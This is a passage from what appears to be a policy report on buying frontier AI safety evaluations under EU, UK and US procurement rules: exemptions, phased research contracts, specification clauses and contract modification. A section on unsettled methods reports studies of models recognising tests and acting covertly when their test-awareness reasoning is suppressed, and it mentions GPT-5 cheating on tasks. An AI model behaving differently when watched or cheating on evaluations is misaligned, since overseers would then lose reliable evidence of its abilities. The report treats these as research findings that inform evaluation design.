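Buyers would have to give quality at least 30% of the marks, or explain how else they will secure it. The minimum would rise to 50% for labour-intensive contracts, which the leaked draft defined as those where labour makes up at least half the value. Most evaluation contracts would probably meet that definition, since evaluators spend most of their money on specialists.

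Even the higher minimum is too low for evaluations. In the earlier comparison under DSIT's weights, a firm that scored 80% for quality and bid £5 million beat a rival that scored 65% and bid £4 million. If quality and price each carried half the marks, the rival would win by 82.5 marks to 80. Buyers could still choose weights like DSIT's, so the change would matter mainly to those that now buy on price alone.

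The limit on turnover requirements would make more difference. Buyers could require a yearly turnover of at most half the contract's value, so the maximum requirement for a €1.5 million contract would fall from €3 million to €750,000. Buyers also couldn't normally require experience of public contracts, which many young evaluators lack.

### American and British evaluators

The European Commission's leaked draft proposal would let buyers favour European suppliers, a policy the Commission calls "European preference". A buyer could restrict a competition to firms from the EU and from countries to which the EU has promised access for that kind of purchase. It could also give those firms extra marks or reject bids with too little European or "covered" content.

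The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement would usually cover American and British evaluators. The services that the EU has opened under it include computer services and technical testing, but not research and development. An American firm would therefore have a strong claim to bid for routine tests of new models, but a weaker claim to help develop a new test suite. Much would depend on whether the buyer classifies the contract as research, as DSIT did with its £5 million contract.

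Firms without such a claim already have little protection. As Clifford Chance explains, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that suppliers from countries without a procurement agreement can't rely on the rights in the directives. The proposal would mainly give buyers clearer ways to exclude these firms. It would also let the Commission make exclusion compulsory, and withdraw a country's covered status if that country breaks its promises to EU suppliers.

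Restrictions of this kind could hurt buyers. FAR.AI, which leads the AI Office's weapons lot, and its partner SecureBio are both American. A ministry that limited a similar research contract to European firms could not hire either. The draft has exceptions to compulsory preference, for instance where no European or covered firm can supply the service and there is no reasonable substitute.

An American evaluator might avoid the problem by opening a European subsidiary with real staff, since a company's origin would depend mainly on where it is incorporated and does substantial business. But the draft's security rules would still let buyers consider who owns a supplier and whether foreign law could force it to disclose sensitive information. They also mention sensitive assets and technology with both civilian and military uses, categories that fit a private suite of hacking tests well. The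 security rules could therefore matter more to American and British evaluators than the preference rules. A buyer that wants foreign expertise could keep the tests on its own computers and let the evaluator's staff work there.

### Progress and timetable

The proposal is at an early stage in the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. National governments are still collecting views on it. Sweden, for example, began a consultation on 8 October (Regeringskansliet, 2026).

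Before the proposal, seventeen member states said they would prefer a directive, which would leave them room to write national rules. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first impact assessment in April 2026 and approved a revised one in June with reservations. Clifford Chance expects the European preference, quality and security provisions to change most during the negotiations.

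Jones Day, another law firm, thinks adoption is unlikely before late 2027. The rules would apply two years after adoption, so buyers could start using them around the end of 2029 at the earliest. Clifford Chance thinks the negotiations could last until 2028 or even 2030, which would delay the start until the early 2030s. Governments that want evaluations before then should plan to buy them under the present rules.

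### The €1.5 million purchase under the new rules

Suppose the Act applies by early 2030 and the draft's time limits survive. The buyer could use the innovation procedure for both the suite and the later tests:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | Buyer describes the problem and opens the consultation |
| 1 May 2030 | Consultation closes |
| 1 September 2030 | Three evaluators begin development |
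| 1 December 2031 | Buyer validates one suite |
| Up to December 2036 | Buyer orders tests from the winning evaluator |

This timetable is almost the same as that of an innovation partnership. Work starts six months after the notice, and a usable suite is ready 15 months later. With the same budget, the buyer would run out of money long before 2036. It should also limit its purchases to about two years and require the evaluator to replace tasks that most new models can complete.

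The open procedure with negotiation would be faster because it avoids the seven weeks that shortlisting takes in the present negotiated procedure. Firms could start writing tenders on 1 March, and an evaluator could start work around late July. The buyer could put the suite in one lot and the model tests and red-teaming in another, and negotiate over both. To keep bidders' costs down, it could ask for first tenders of perhaps ten pages and request full test plans only from the firms that reach the last round.

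## Buying evaluations as research

A buyer can pay for the research alone and hold a separate competition if it decides to use the result, rather than combining development and purchase in an innovation partnership. Most of procurement law may then not apply, including the minimum bidding periods and the required wait before signing the contract.

### The EU's research exemption

Directive 2014/24/EU applies to research and development services only if the benefits go exclusively to the buyer, for use in its own affairs, and the buyer pays for the whole service (Article 14, reproduced on the UK's legislation website under the heading *Scope, Definitions and General Principles*, 2016).

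A buyer therefore has more rules to follow if it keeps the results for its own use. According to the Directive's preamble, the EU left shared projects out to encourage industry to share the cost of research. The preamble also makes clear that the Directive still applies if the evaluator publishes an account of its work, as long as only the buyer may use the results. It also applies if the sharing of results is fictitious or the contribution to the cost is only symbolic.

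| Arrangement for a new cyber test suite | Does the Directive apply? |
|---|---|
| The buyer pays in full and only it may use the suite | Yes |
| The same, but the evaluator publishes a paper about the work | Yes |
| The evaluator pays 1% of the cost and gets no rights | Almost certainly |
| The buyer pays in full and publishes the suite | No |
| The buyer pays in full and the evaluator may license the suite to other governments | Probably not |
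| The evaluator pays a third of the cost and keeps the commercial rights | No |

Leaving the copyright with the evaluator is not enough by itself, because what matters is who may use the suite. Under the preamble to the European Union's Directive, a buyer acquires a service by obtaining its benefits, whether or not it owns anything as a result.

The exemption is awkward for evaluations because the simplest way to qualify is to publish the test, which lets developers train on it. Licensing the test to other governments looks like the best compromise. If the UK's AI Security Institute could run a test that a French ministry had paid for, the ministry would not be the only one to benefit, but developers still wouldn't see the questions. The evaluator would need a realistic chance of selling such licences, or a court might treat the sharing as fictitious.

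Some EU law still applies to a contract outside the Directive. If evaluators in other member states would plausibly want the work, the EU treaties require a degree of openness. A buyer that pays well above the market price may be giving the evaluator unlawful State aid. A small competition is therefore sensible even when the Directive doesn't require one.

### The UK's looser test

The UK research exemption, in Schedule 2 to the *Procurement Act 2023*, requires that the buyer intend the research to benefit the public and that the contract include no goods or works. It has no rule about who pays or who may use the results. A secret test suite could qualify, since models are tested to protect the public.

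Under the UK government's *Guidance* on exempted contracts, updated in October 2025, a buyer whose contract mixes research with something else has to ask whether it could reasonably buy the main non-research part separately. If it could, the exemption doesn't cover the contract. A British buyer therefore couldn't safely put a new test suite and three years of routine testing into one exempt contract, though it may consider the cost of running two contracts when deciding whether buying separately is reasonable.

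### Whether rerunning a test is research

DSIT classed its £5 million contract for cyber and autonomy evaluations as research services, but a court would look at the work itself rather than the buyer's label. Article 14 lists a code for "test and evaluation", although the EU's classification puts it under research on security and defence materials. Ordinary technical testing has a code outside the research group.

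A test of a new model is not research merely because it produces new information. An annual car inspection also produces new information about the car, and nobody calls it research. One could argue that every test of a new model meets the UK definition, which includes research "directed mainly at generating scientific or technical knowledge" for a particular objective, because nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it. But the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to measuring research spending, excludes routine testing. Its criteria for research are that the work is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and reproducible.

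Elicitation makes it hard to tell research from a testing service. At €1,200 a day, €40,000 buys about 33 days of an evaluator's work. An evaluator that spends 25 of those days running fixed tasks and writing up the scores is providing a testing service. The contract looks much more like research if the evaluator spends them working out new ways to draw out the model's ability, without knowing in advance which will work. A buyer that wants to rely on the exemption should ask bidders for this breakdown of days and keep it.

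Whether a private test counts as research makes little difference in the EU if the buyer pays for it in full, because the Directive applies either way. It matters more in the UK, where a broad definition of research would let a department buy nearly all its evaluations outside the Act.

### Pre-commercial procurement

Pre-commercial procurement is the EU's standard way of using the exemption. Under the definition in the EU's research funding rules, which EU Monitor reproduces, the buyer and suppliers share risks and benefits under market conditions, suppliers compete in phases, and the research stays separate from any purchase in commercial volumes. The European Commission set out the method in a 2007 communication, and no EU law yet governs it in detail.

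The buyer usually signs a framework contract with several suppliers at the start and then orders each phase separately. For a suite of cyber evaluations, the phases might look like this:

1. **Design.** Each supplier writes a risk model, drafts a few sample tasks and explains how the buyer could check that the suite works. The buyer drops the weakest plans before anyone has built much.
2. **Prototype.** The remaining suppliers each build part of a suite, such as one practice network, and run it on older models. The buyer can compare the scores and ask why they differ.
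3. **Field test.** The last suppliers finish a first version and run it on new models as they come out, preferably on the buyer's own computers and with its staff present.

The Commission's 2007 communication advises buyers to keep at least two suppliers until the end, so that they can still choose between them when they buy. An innovation partnership can end with only one supplier.

Suppliers normally keep the intellectual property, and the buyer gets the right to use the results. Because ownership has value, suppliers should charge less than they would for exclusive development. The supplier shares the risk through this discount, which also helps to show that the payment isn't State aid.

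When the research ends, the buyer does not have to buy anything. If it wants regular testing, it holds a new competition under the normal rules, and firms that took no part in the research can bid. The buyer's licence must therefore let its contractors run the test suite. Otherwise, a new firm could win the work and be unable to do it.

### Two suites for the hypothetical buyer

Suppose the buyer with €1.5 million for three years of cyber-offence evaluations uses this method. The innovation partnership in the previous section paid each partner €40,000 for the risk model, €120,000 for a prototype and €340,000 for a full suite. If suppliers accept 25% less because they keep the rights, the research costs €900,000:

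| Phase | Suppliers | Length | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 4 months | €30,000 | €120,000 |
| Prototype | 3 | 5 months | €90,000 | €270,000 |
| Field test | 2 | 6 months | €255,000 | €510,000 |

The other €600,000 pays for nine model tests at €40,000 and four red-teaming exercises at €60,000. The innovation partnership left enough for 14 tests and four exercises, so the buyer gets five fewer tests here but gains a second finished suite and a real choice of supplier.

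If the buyer publishes its notice on 1 March 2027 and work starts on 1 June, with a month between phases to assess the results, the field test ends on 31 October 2028. An open procedure for the regular testing would take until about mid-February 2029. That is about two months later than in the innovation partnership, but the buyer would have six months of field-test results on two to five new models.

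The 25% discount is the weakest assumption here. A supplier that reaches the end gives up €125,000 and would need to sell, say, five licences at €25,000 to recover it. Selling a cyber suite to developers, the obvious customers, would give them the questions, so the remaining buyers are other governments and a few research institutes. If suppliers offered no discount, the research would cost €1.2 million, and the remaining €300,000 would cover six tests and one exercise.

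Pre-commercial procurement makes much more sense for a group of governments than for one. If four of them split the €900,000, each pays €225,000 and can use both suites. The hypothetical buyer would then have enough left for 25 model tests and four exercises. The four would have to agree on a risk model, which may take longer than the competition, but they all need warning of much the same attacks.

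They would also need people who can run it. In *EU Innovation Act*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Wolf argues that buying innovation takes in-depth technical and legal knowledge, and expects many municipal bodies to struggle without outside help. A small ministry buying its first evaluation would probably struggle too.

### The UK's AI tutoring programme

In 2026 the UK's DSIT used the research exemption to pay companies to develop AI tutors for pupils in England. This is a useful model for buying safety evaluations, although the programme had nothing to do with dangerous abilities. DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* offered up to eight identical contracts. Tender Tracker's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026) lists an estimated total of £2.4 million, or £300,000 each.

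The Department for Education (2026) began consulting companies on 13 February. DSIT published its tender notice on 17 April and gave firms until 5 May to express interest. It then ran what it called an informal process, with a qualification stage followed by two rounds of scoring. It invited some suppliers directly and let others apply. It published its first award notice on 16 June, 60 days after the tender notice. The Act didn't require most of this, and DSIT said it had borrowed only some elements of the normal rules.

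The most useful part is the division of rights. The companies and the government jointly design a standard for a good AI tutor. DSIT owns the standard and will share it with the whole market through an online reading room, but each company keeps the rights to its own prototype. The contracts don't cover buying tutoring tools, which would need a separate procurement.

A buyer of evaluations could divide the work in the same way. The shared standard would be a reference procedure setting out how many times to repeat each task, how much effort to put into elicitation and how to report uncertainty. The government could publish it without helping a model to cheat. The evaluators that wrote the tasks would keep them private. In the EU, publishing the standard would also help show that the buyer wasn't the only one to benefit.

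Other features of DSIT's tender would work badly for evaluations. DSIT required each bidder to have a product already in use, and either an educational technology business or an AI business operating at scale. A similar rule for evaluations would favour large consultancies over small specialist groups. Letting suppliers help write a standard is also risky, since each will want one that suits its own methods. The government is separately working with teachers to build a benchmark for AI tutors, according to its web page *AI Classroom Tutors*. A buyer of evaluations should likewise have people of its own who can overrule the suppliers.

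Exempt contracts also give outsiders less protection. Schools Week's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* reports that Google was among the eight winners, with a contract worth £360,000 including VAT, but that a few weeks later it had left the list and PA Consulting had joined. The government declined to discuss the negotiations. A losing bidder couldn't have used the Act's remedies to find out why PA Consulting got the place.

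DSIT has also run research competitions in successive phases. Find Tender's *Project_9906 AI Tools for Education Phase 2* describes one for tools that help teachers assess pupils' progress. The competition built on an earlier phase, allowed up to ten contracts within a £1 million budget, and excluded purchase of the finished tools. This is close to pre-commercial procurement, though it has a different name.

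### The proposed European Innovation Act

The European Innovation Act would cover all research-only contracts, so Article 14's distinction between private and shared results would disappear. Contracts for secret and published evaluation suites would then fall under the same rules.

In *The European Innovation Act, tested*, Schrepel (2026) counts 28 articles on research buying among the Act's 41. The Act would require buyers to consult the market, award several contracts in parallel, run the work in phases, give innovation 15% of the marks and leave intellectual property with the contractor. They would also have to evaluate offers within two months, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act*. A buyer with good reason could depart from the phases or keep the intellectual property itself.

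The European Commission's main aim is to increase spending. It says research makes up about 0.6% of public procurement in the EU, or €17 billion a year, compared with 3.5% in the US and 5% in South Korea. It blames some of the gap on the lack of common rules, which it says also makes joint purchases by several countries rarer than they should be. If the Commission is right, the Act would make a shared cyber suite easier to buy.

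The eligibility rules would do more harm to evaluations. Buyers would have to open research contracts to firms from the EU and from countries whose agreements with it cover research, currently those in the European Economic Area and the Western Balkans. At least half the research would have to take place in the EU or those countries. American and British firms, including FAR.AI, would normally be ineligible.

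One exception applies when too few bidders meet the requirements or the cost would be disproportionate. The buyer could then admit firms from countries that have a procurement agreement with the EU, even if the agreement doesn't cover research. A buyer might be able to show that too few bidders qualify to test for biological weapons risks, because few groups have the skills. This would be harder to show for cyber offence, which more companies can test. An American firm with a European subsidiary would also face uncertainty because, as Schrepel notes, the proposal doesn't define "control of a third country" or "substantive business operations".

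Today a firm that loses a contract for a private, fully paid evaluation suite can use the Directive's remedies, but the move to the new Act could take them away. Schrepel found no review procedure, fines or supervisory authority for buyers that ignore the rules.

The Commission's internal review board gave the impact assessment two negative opinions before publication. The European Parliament's research service published a briefing on the proposal on 16 October (Europalov, *Forordning om europeisk innovasjon*, 2026). The negotiations have barely begun.

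### American routes to the same work

US federal agencies have more ways to buy research, and several of them lie outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

With a broad agency announcement, an agency publishes its research interests and invites proposals, often accepting them for a year or more. Scientists judge each proposal on its merits rather than against a common specification, because two groups may propose completely different work. US law counts this process as competition. An agency could use such an announcement to fund new methods for detecting hidden abilities, but not to order routine tests of each new model.

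In a commercial solutions opening, the agency describes a problem and companies reply with short pitches. The agency invites full proposals only from companies whose pitches it likes, which keeps costs down for small firms. It can use this route only to buy something commercial and innovative at a fixed price. The Defense Department has permanent authority to use commercial solutions openings. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its staff to use them by default for software, together with "other transactions".

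An other transaction is an agreement that is neither an ordinary contract nor a grant, so most procurement rules don't apply. For a prototype, the Defense Department must normally involve a company that does little traditional defence work, a small business or a nonprofit research institution, or have private partners pay a third of the cost. Most specialist evaluators would easily qualify. If the department chose the supplier competitively and the supplier completes the prototype, the department can award a follow-on production contract without another competition.

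In 2018 the Government Accountability Office upheld Oracle's protest against a large follow-on award for cloud services, partly because the supplier hadn't first finished the prototype, which is a condition of such awards. The parties to an evaluation project should write down what counts as a finished evaluation suite before they start, or a rival could make the same complaint.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay its partner. The partner can contribute the same resources as well as money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology used CRADAs to bring more than 200 organisations into its AI safety consortium in 2024.

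| American route | What it could buy | Nearest European equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Broad agency announcement | New test methods | An open call under the research exemption |
| Commercial solutions opening | A new or adapted test suite | The UK's competitive flexible procedure |
| Other transaction with follow-on production | A prototype suite, then regular testing | Innovation partnership |
| Cooperative research agreement | Nothing, since the government doesn't pay | Unpaid access agreements with developers |

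CAISI can't use the Defense Department's prototype law because Congress grants such authority agency by agency. It can use ordinary contracts, broad agency announcements, grants and cooperative research agreements.

The ordinary rules have also been changing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation back to what is required by law or needed for sound buying. Officials released the new text in parts during 2025, and agencies began using it through temporary departures from the old rules, ahead of formal rulemaking. The changes matter less for research than for routine testing. Congress wrote the competition rule behind broad agency announcements into law, so officials can't delete it themselves, and the Regulation never covered other transactions or CRADAs. An evaluator that wants to sell routine tests to an American agency should check which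 text that agency now applies.

### What American agencies have bought

CAISI's award to SecureBio was for evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio mentioned the award when announcing its AI Office work, but did not state the award's value or legal form.

The Defense Department has also bought some testing. In February 2024 it chose Scale AI, a data company, to design a framework for testing large language models for military use. It also ran a red-teaming pilot with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in models that summarise medical notes or answer medical questions. The department announced in January 2025 that they had found more than 800 potential weaknesses and biases. This testing was for the department's own uses and provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

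The department has put far more money into the models themselves. In mid-2025 it signed prototype agreements with several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million each. Each ceiling is roughly twenty times the AI Office's whole evaluation tender.

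## Specifying an evaluation while the methods are changing

A buyer of regular testing has to specify what each test involves, whichever procedure it uses, and the evaluator may work to that specification for years. Researchers are still revising their views on how hard the tasks should be, how much effort testers should put in, whether models behave normally during tests, and what the scores mean.

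### Why the methods are unsettled

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, counted in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The software tasks in its original set mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but within about five weeks the best models could complete almost everything in that one too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A buyer with that result would know only that the model's time horizon was somewhere between most of a working day and more than eight working days.

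Replacing a saturated test is expensive, partly because someone has to find out how long the new tasks take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is over half the hypothetical buyer's €1.5 million, and it doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

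Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. If that is typical, tests make models look safer than they are. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work on models that anyone can download,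 where adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers. A buyer can't apply a standard correction for this effect, so the evaluator has to check each model.

Scores also depend on the tester's choice of prompts. Before *EvalDetectBench*, another team had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, scores rose by up to 0.08. They also found that questions chosen for one model could do little better than guessing on another. A contract that fixes the prompts for three years could understate the abilities of later models, because the prompts would suit the model they were tuned on.

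Even an accurate score can mislead a buyer about risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who answered biology questions on a computer with a language model to others who had only the internet. The model raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on the Virology Capabilities Test from 0.051 to 0.277. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and people who used the models more did no better.

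Those researchers suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps an untrained novice, and that their own trial may understate what practised users could do. Newer models may also give better laboratory guidance. The two studies support quite different thresholds for the same score, which matters to the AI Office because SecureBio is fitting the Virology Capabilities Test into its risk model.

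There is a similar dispute about software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks that favour tasks a computer can mark. The comparison uses little data from Anthropic, so the gap may be smaller there. Cyber tests have the same weakness, since a practice network with a few planted flaws is much tidier than a real company's.

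### Ten doublings in three years

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. A 36-month contract would span ten doublings, which multiply the time horizon by 2^10, or about 1,000. If the trend held, models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that would take one person more than 13 years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the answer changes a great deal with the doubling time:

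| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, close to the pace Cotra gives for 2019–2025 | 5.1 | 35 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,000 times |
| 89 days | 12.3 | 5,100 times |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The estimate had been 109 days before METR changed its set of tasks.

Under any of these assumptions, a fixed test suite would become too easy long before the contract ended. Suppose the hardest tasks take a skilled person 100 hours, and the best model can do 27-hour tasks when the contract starts. If that task length doubles every 3.6 months, newer models would be able to complete half of the hardest tasks after just under seven months. The buyer also loses time before work starts. The AI Office waited at least four months after bids closed, which is longer than one doubling.

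Buyers should be wary of using time horizons as contract thresholds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time fairly robust, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A clause that orders a new evaluation suite "whenever the time horizon rises tenfold" would therefore have an unpredictable effect.

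### Method, output or function

Under Article 42 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a buyer can define a service by its performance or function, by reference to a standard, or by a mixture of these. It can also prescribe the process the supplier must follow, if the process is relevant and proportionate to the contract. For the hypothetical purchase of three years of cyber-offence evaluations, a specification by method might read:

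> For each model, the evaluator will run the 40 tasks in Annex A ten times each, using the prompts and tools in Annex B, and will report the share of attempts that succeed.

Bidders can easily price a clause that requires a fixed set of 40 tasks, and the buyer can check that the evaluator has run them. But the clause becomes less useful as models improve. After a year, several models might complete nearly all the tasks. The evaluator would still have to run them, and the buyer would still have to pay €40,000 each time for a predictable result.

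This kind of clause also carries a legal risk if the buyer copies one evaluator's technique or names its product. Article 42 normally forbids that where it would favour or eliminate particular firms. MHC's *EU Court clarifies technical specification rules* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a Romanian hospital that asked for a modular surgical robot, to which a maker of one-piece robots objected. The Court of Justice ruled that a buyer may require a particular type without adding "or equivalent" only if the need for it follows "inevitably" from the subject of the contract. A buyer that wants the Virology Capabilities Test by name should therefore add "or equivalent" and be ready to judge whether a rival test qualifies.

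A specification by output avoids fixing the method:

> Within 20 working days of each order, the evaluator will deliver a report of at least 40 pages that follows the template in Annex C and covers all eight risk scenarios.

Under this clause, the government pays for a report regardless of how the evaluator divides its time. €40,000 buys 33 days of work. An evaluator that spends five of them drawing out the model's abilities and 28 writing meets the clause just as well as one that does the reverse, and its report will probably be better written.

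With a specification by function, the buyer asks for what it really wants to know:

> Within 20 working days of each order, the evaluator will establish whether the model would let three people with ordinary IT training carry out an intrusion that now takes a skilled team a week.

This clause can last for three years because it doesn't depend on any particular test. However, the buyer will rarely find out whether the answer was right. Suppose one model in ten has this ability. An evaluator that did no testing and always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, and would have a 28% chance of being right about all 12 models in the contract. Article 42 also requires functional requirements to be precise enough for bidders to work out what the buyer wants and for the buyer to choose between them. A clause asking only for "early warning of dangerous cyber abilities" might not be precise enough.

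The best specification probably puts the functional question in the main contract, where it stays fixed, and the current tasks, tools and number of repeats in an annex that the buyer can replace under agreed rules. The required outputs can then be just an answer, the evidence for it and the records of the work. The AI Office did something similar by making workshops on the risk model the first step of each risk lot.

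Small buyers may need an evaluator's help to write the specification. The Directive allows them to take advice before the tender, but if the adviser then wants to bid, the buyer has to give the other bidders the relevant information and enough time to use it. The buyer can exclude the adviser only if nothing else would restore equal treatment.

### Building change into the contract

Under Article 72 of the Directive, a buyer can make changes of any value during a contract if the original procurement documents provided for them in "clear, precise and unequivocal" review clauses or options. The clause must state what may change and under what conditions, and it can't allow a change to the overall nature of the contract. A promise to "update the methods as technology develops" would probably be too vague. This would be safer:

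> Each September, the buyer may replace up to 12 of the 40 tasks, and any of the prompts and tools, for use in later orders. The evaluator will charge for this at the day rates in Annex D, up to €75,000 a year. All new tasks will test cyber-offence abilities.

At €1,200 a day, €75,000 pays for about 62 days, or five days for each new task. The words "for use in later orders" stop the buyer from changing the method after seeing a result it dislikes.

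The whole budget might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Price | What the buyer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: risk model and ten sample tasks | €80,000 | Whether to continue |
| Stage 2: suite of 40 tasks | €270,000 | Whether the suite is good enough to use |
| Two annual method reviews | €150,000 | Which tasks to replace |
| Work orders for model tests and red-teaming | Up to €1 million | Which models to test, and for how long |

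The point between the two stages is a stage gate. If the sample tasks are poor, the buyer can stop after spending €80,000, provided the contract allows it. Without the gate, the buyer might discover the problem only after spending €350,000.

For each model, the buyer then issues a work order that names the model, the question and a maximum number of days. The evaluator replies with a plan and starts work when the buyer approves it. Prices come from a rate card, which lists the day rates that bidders competed on for each type of specialist. The evaluator charges for computing at cost. Day rates reward slow work, so each order needs a maximum. Under this arrangement, the evaluator can spend 33 days on a model that behaves strangely and 10 on a minor update.

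The annual review needs some overlap between old and new tasks, as METR's experience shows. A buyer that replaced 12 tasks and saw scores fall couldn't tell whether the new models were weaker or the new tasks harder. Running both versions on the same two models would show how much of the drop comes from the tasks.

A buyer can't modify a contract once the supplier has finished the work, the buyer has definitively accepted it and the supplier has issued its final invoice, even if the buyer hasn't yet paid. DeBandt's *Clarifications from the CJEU*, a Belgian law firm's note, reports this Court of Justice ruling, which concerned an Austrian school project whose owner gave a contractor more work a week after the final invoice. So if the buyer purchases the suite as a separate contract and signs it off, it can't add tasks a year later by modification. Keeping the reviews in the same contract as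 the suite avoids this problem.

### How far a buyer can change a signed contract

If the original documents didn't provide for a change, the buyer needs another legal ground. These are the main ones for a contract worth 1.5 million in euros or pounds, under Article 72 and under section 74 and Schedule 8 of the UK's Procurement Act 2023:

| Ground | EU limit | UK limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Below €140,000 in total | Below £135,018 in total |
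| Extra services that a different supplier couldn't provide without serious difficulty and duplicated cost | €750,000 each time | £750,000 each time |
| Circumstances the buyer couldn't have foreseen | €750,000 each time | £750,000 each time |
| A known risk named in the original notice | No such ground | £750,000 each time |
| Changes that are not substantial | No fixed sum | No fixed sum, but at most 3.6 months longer or shorter |

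Suppose models improve faster than the buyer expected, and the buyer wants to replace 30 tasks in the first review instead of 12. At five days per task, this costs €180,000, which is €105,000 more than the contract provides. The extra cost is within the limit for small changes. If the buyer does the same in the second review, the total extra cost reaches €210,000 and exceeds the limit, because EU rules limit the combined value of successive small changes.

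The buyer could then look for a ground for changing the contract that has the higher limit, but it would struggle to claim that it hadn't foreseen faster models. It might more easily argue that a different supplier's tasks wouldn't work with the existing suite, though it would need real technical or economic reasons. DSIT's two 50% increases for Pattern Labs and Turing Innovations suggest that buyers find the higher limit useful. A larger review budget in the original contract would be simpler and would let rival bidders compete for it.

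The limit for small changes can cover how the buyer pays as well as how much. The Swedish police had agreed fixed prices for towing vehicles up to 10 km, and later extended the distance to 50 km, raised the fixed prices and cut the rate per kilometre. According to MHC's *EU Court on procurement contract changes*, the Court of Justice held that a buyer can make such a change, even if it might have changed who won, unless it fundamentally shifts the balance of the contract. A buyer of evaluations could probably move from a fixed price per test to day rates on the same basis, if the total hardly changed.

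The UK's known-risk ground is narrower than its name suggests. The buyer must have named the risk in the tender notice or transparency notice, and the risk must be one that, by its nature, the contract couldn't deal with. A May 2026 discussion paper from the UK's Government Commercial Function warns against using the ground to put off problems that the buyer could have solved in the contract. Ageing tests are such a problem, since a review clause can deal with them. The ground is more likely to cover a developer's decision to close the type of access that the tests rely on. For a call-off under a framework, the risk has to appear in the framework's own notice, which the buyer may not have written.

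Schedule 8 also lets defence authorities modify a contract to take advantage of new technology. This power would suit evaluations well, but other buyers cannot use it. Shorter contracts have tighter limits on changes. Under the present Act, a contract like DSIT's for chemical and biological tests, worth £950,000 and lasting at most 18 months, could grow by up to £95,000 as a small modification. Extending it by more than about eight weeks would count as a substantial modification.

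### Accepting the work

The buyer needs to decide whether to pay for a test without relying on its results, and can do this by checking how the evaluator carried it out.

The evaluator should record each elicitation technique it tried, the days and computing power it used, and the model's score after each round. If the scores over four rounds were 20%, 31%, 36% and 37%, further effort would probably add little. If they were 20%, 31%, 42% and 53%, the evaluator ran out of time while the score was still rising, and the report should present 53% as a minimum. The buyer can accept either report, but shouldn't accept one that gives only the final score.

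The contract should also describe the attacker whose effort the evaluator is trying to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gives 75% on this point to a policy that tied the effort to the resources of likely attackers but didn't say what those resources were. A buyer could specify, for example, three people with €50,000 and a month to work.

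The evaluator has skilled people attempt the same tasks as the model, which gives the buyer a human baseline for interpreting the model's score. The baseline has to include failed attempts, because leaving them out makes tasks look quicker for people than they are. When ErnestScribbler included failed attempts in METR's data, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Human baselines become unaffordable as tasks get longer. If two people attempt each of 40 eight-hour tasks, the work takes 80 person-days and costs €96,000 at €1,200 a day. With 32-hour tasks it costs €384,000, which is more than the whole suite costs. A buyer could ask for baselines on ten of the 32-hour tasks, at €96,000, and require the evaluator to mark all other human completion times in the report as estimates.

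Unlike a score, logs show how a model reached its answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The buyer should receive the full logs, with enough detail on settings and software for someone else to rerun the tasks.

Rerunning an evaluation won't give exactly the same score, so the contract needs to set a tolerance for the difference. If the evaluator and the buyer each make 100 attempts and the model's true success rate is 50%, their results will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20 by chance alone. A buyer that rejected work over a five-point difference would reject a lot of good work.

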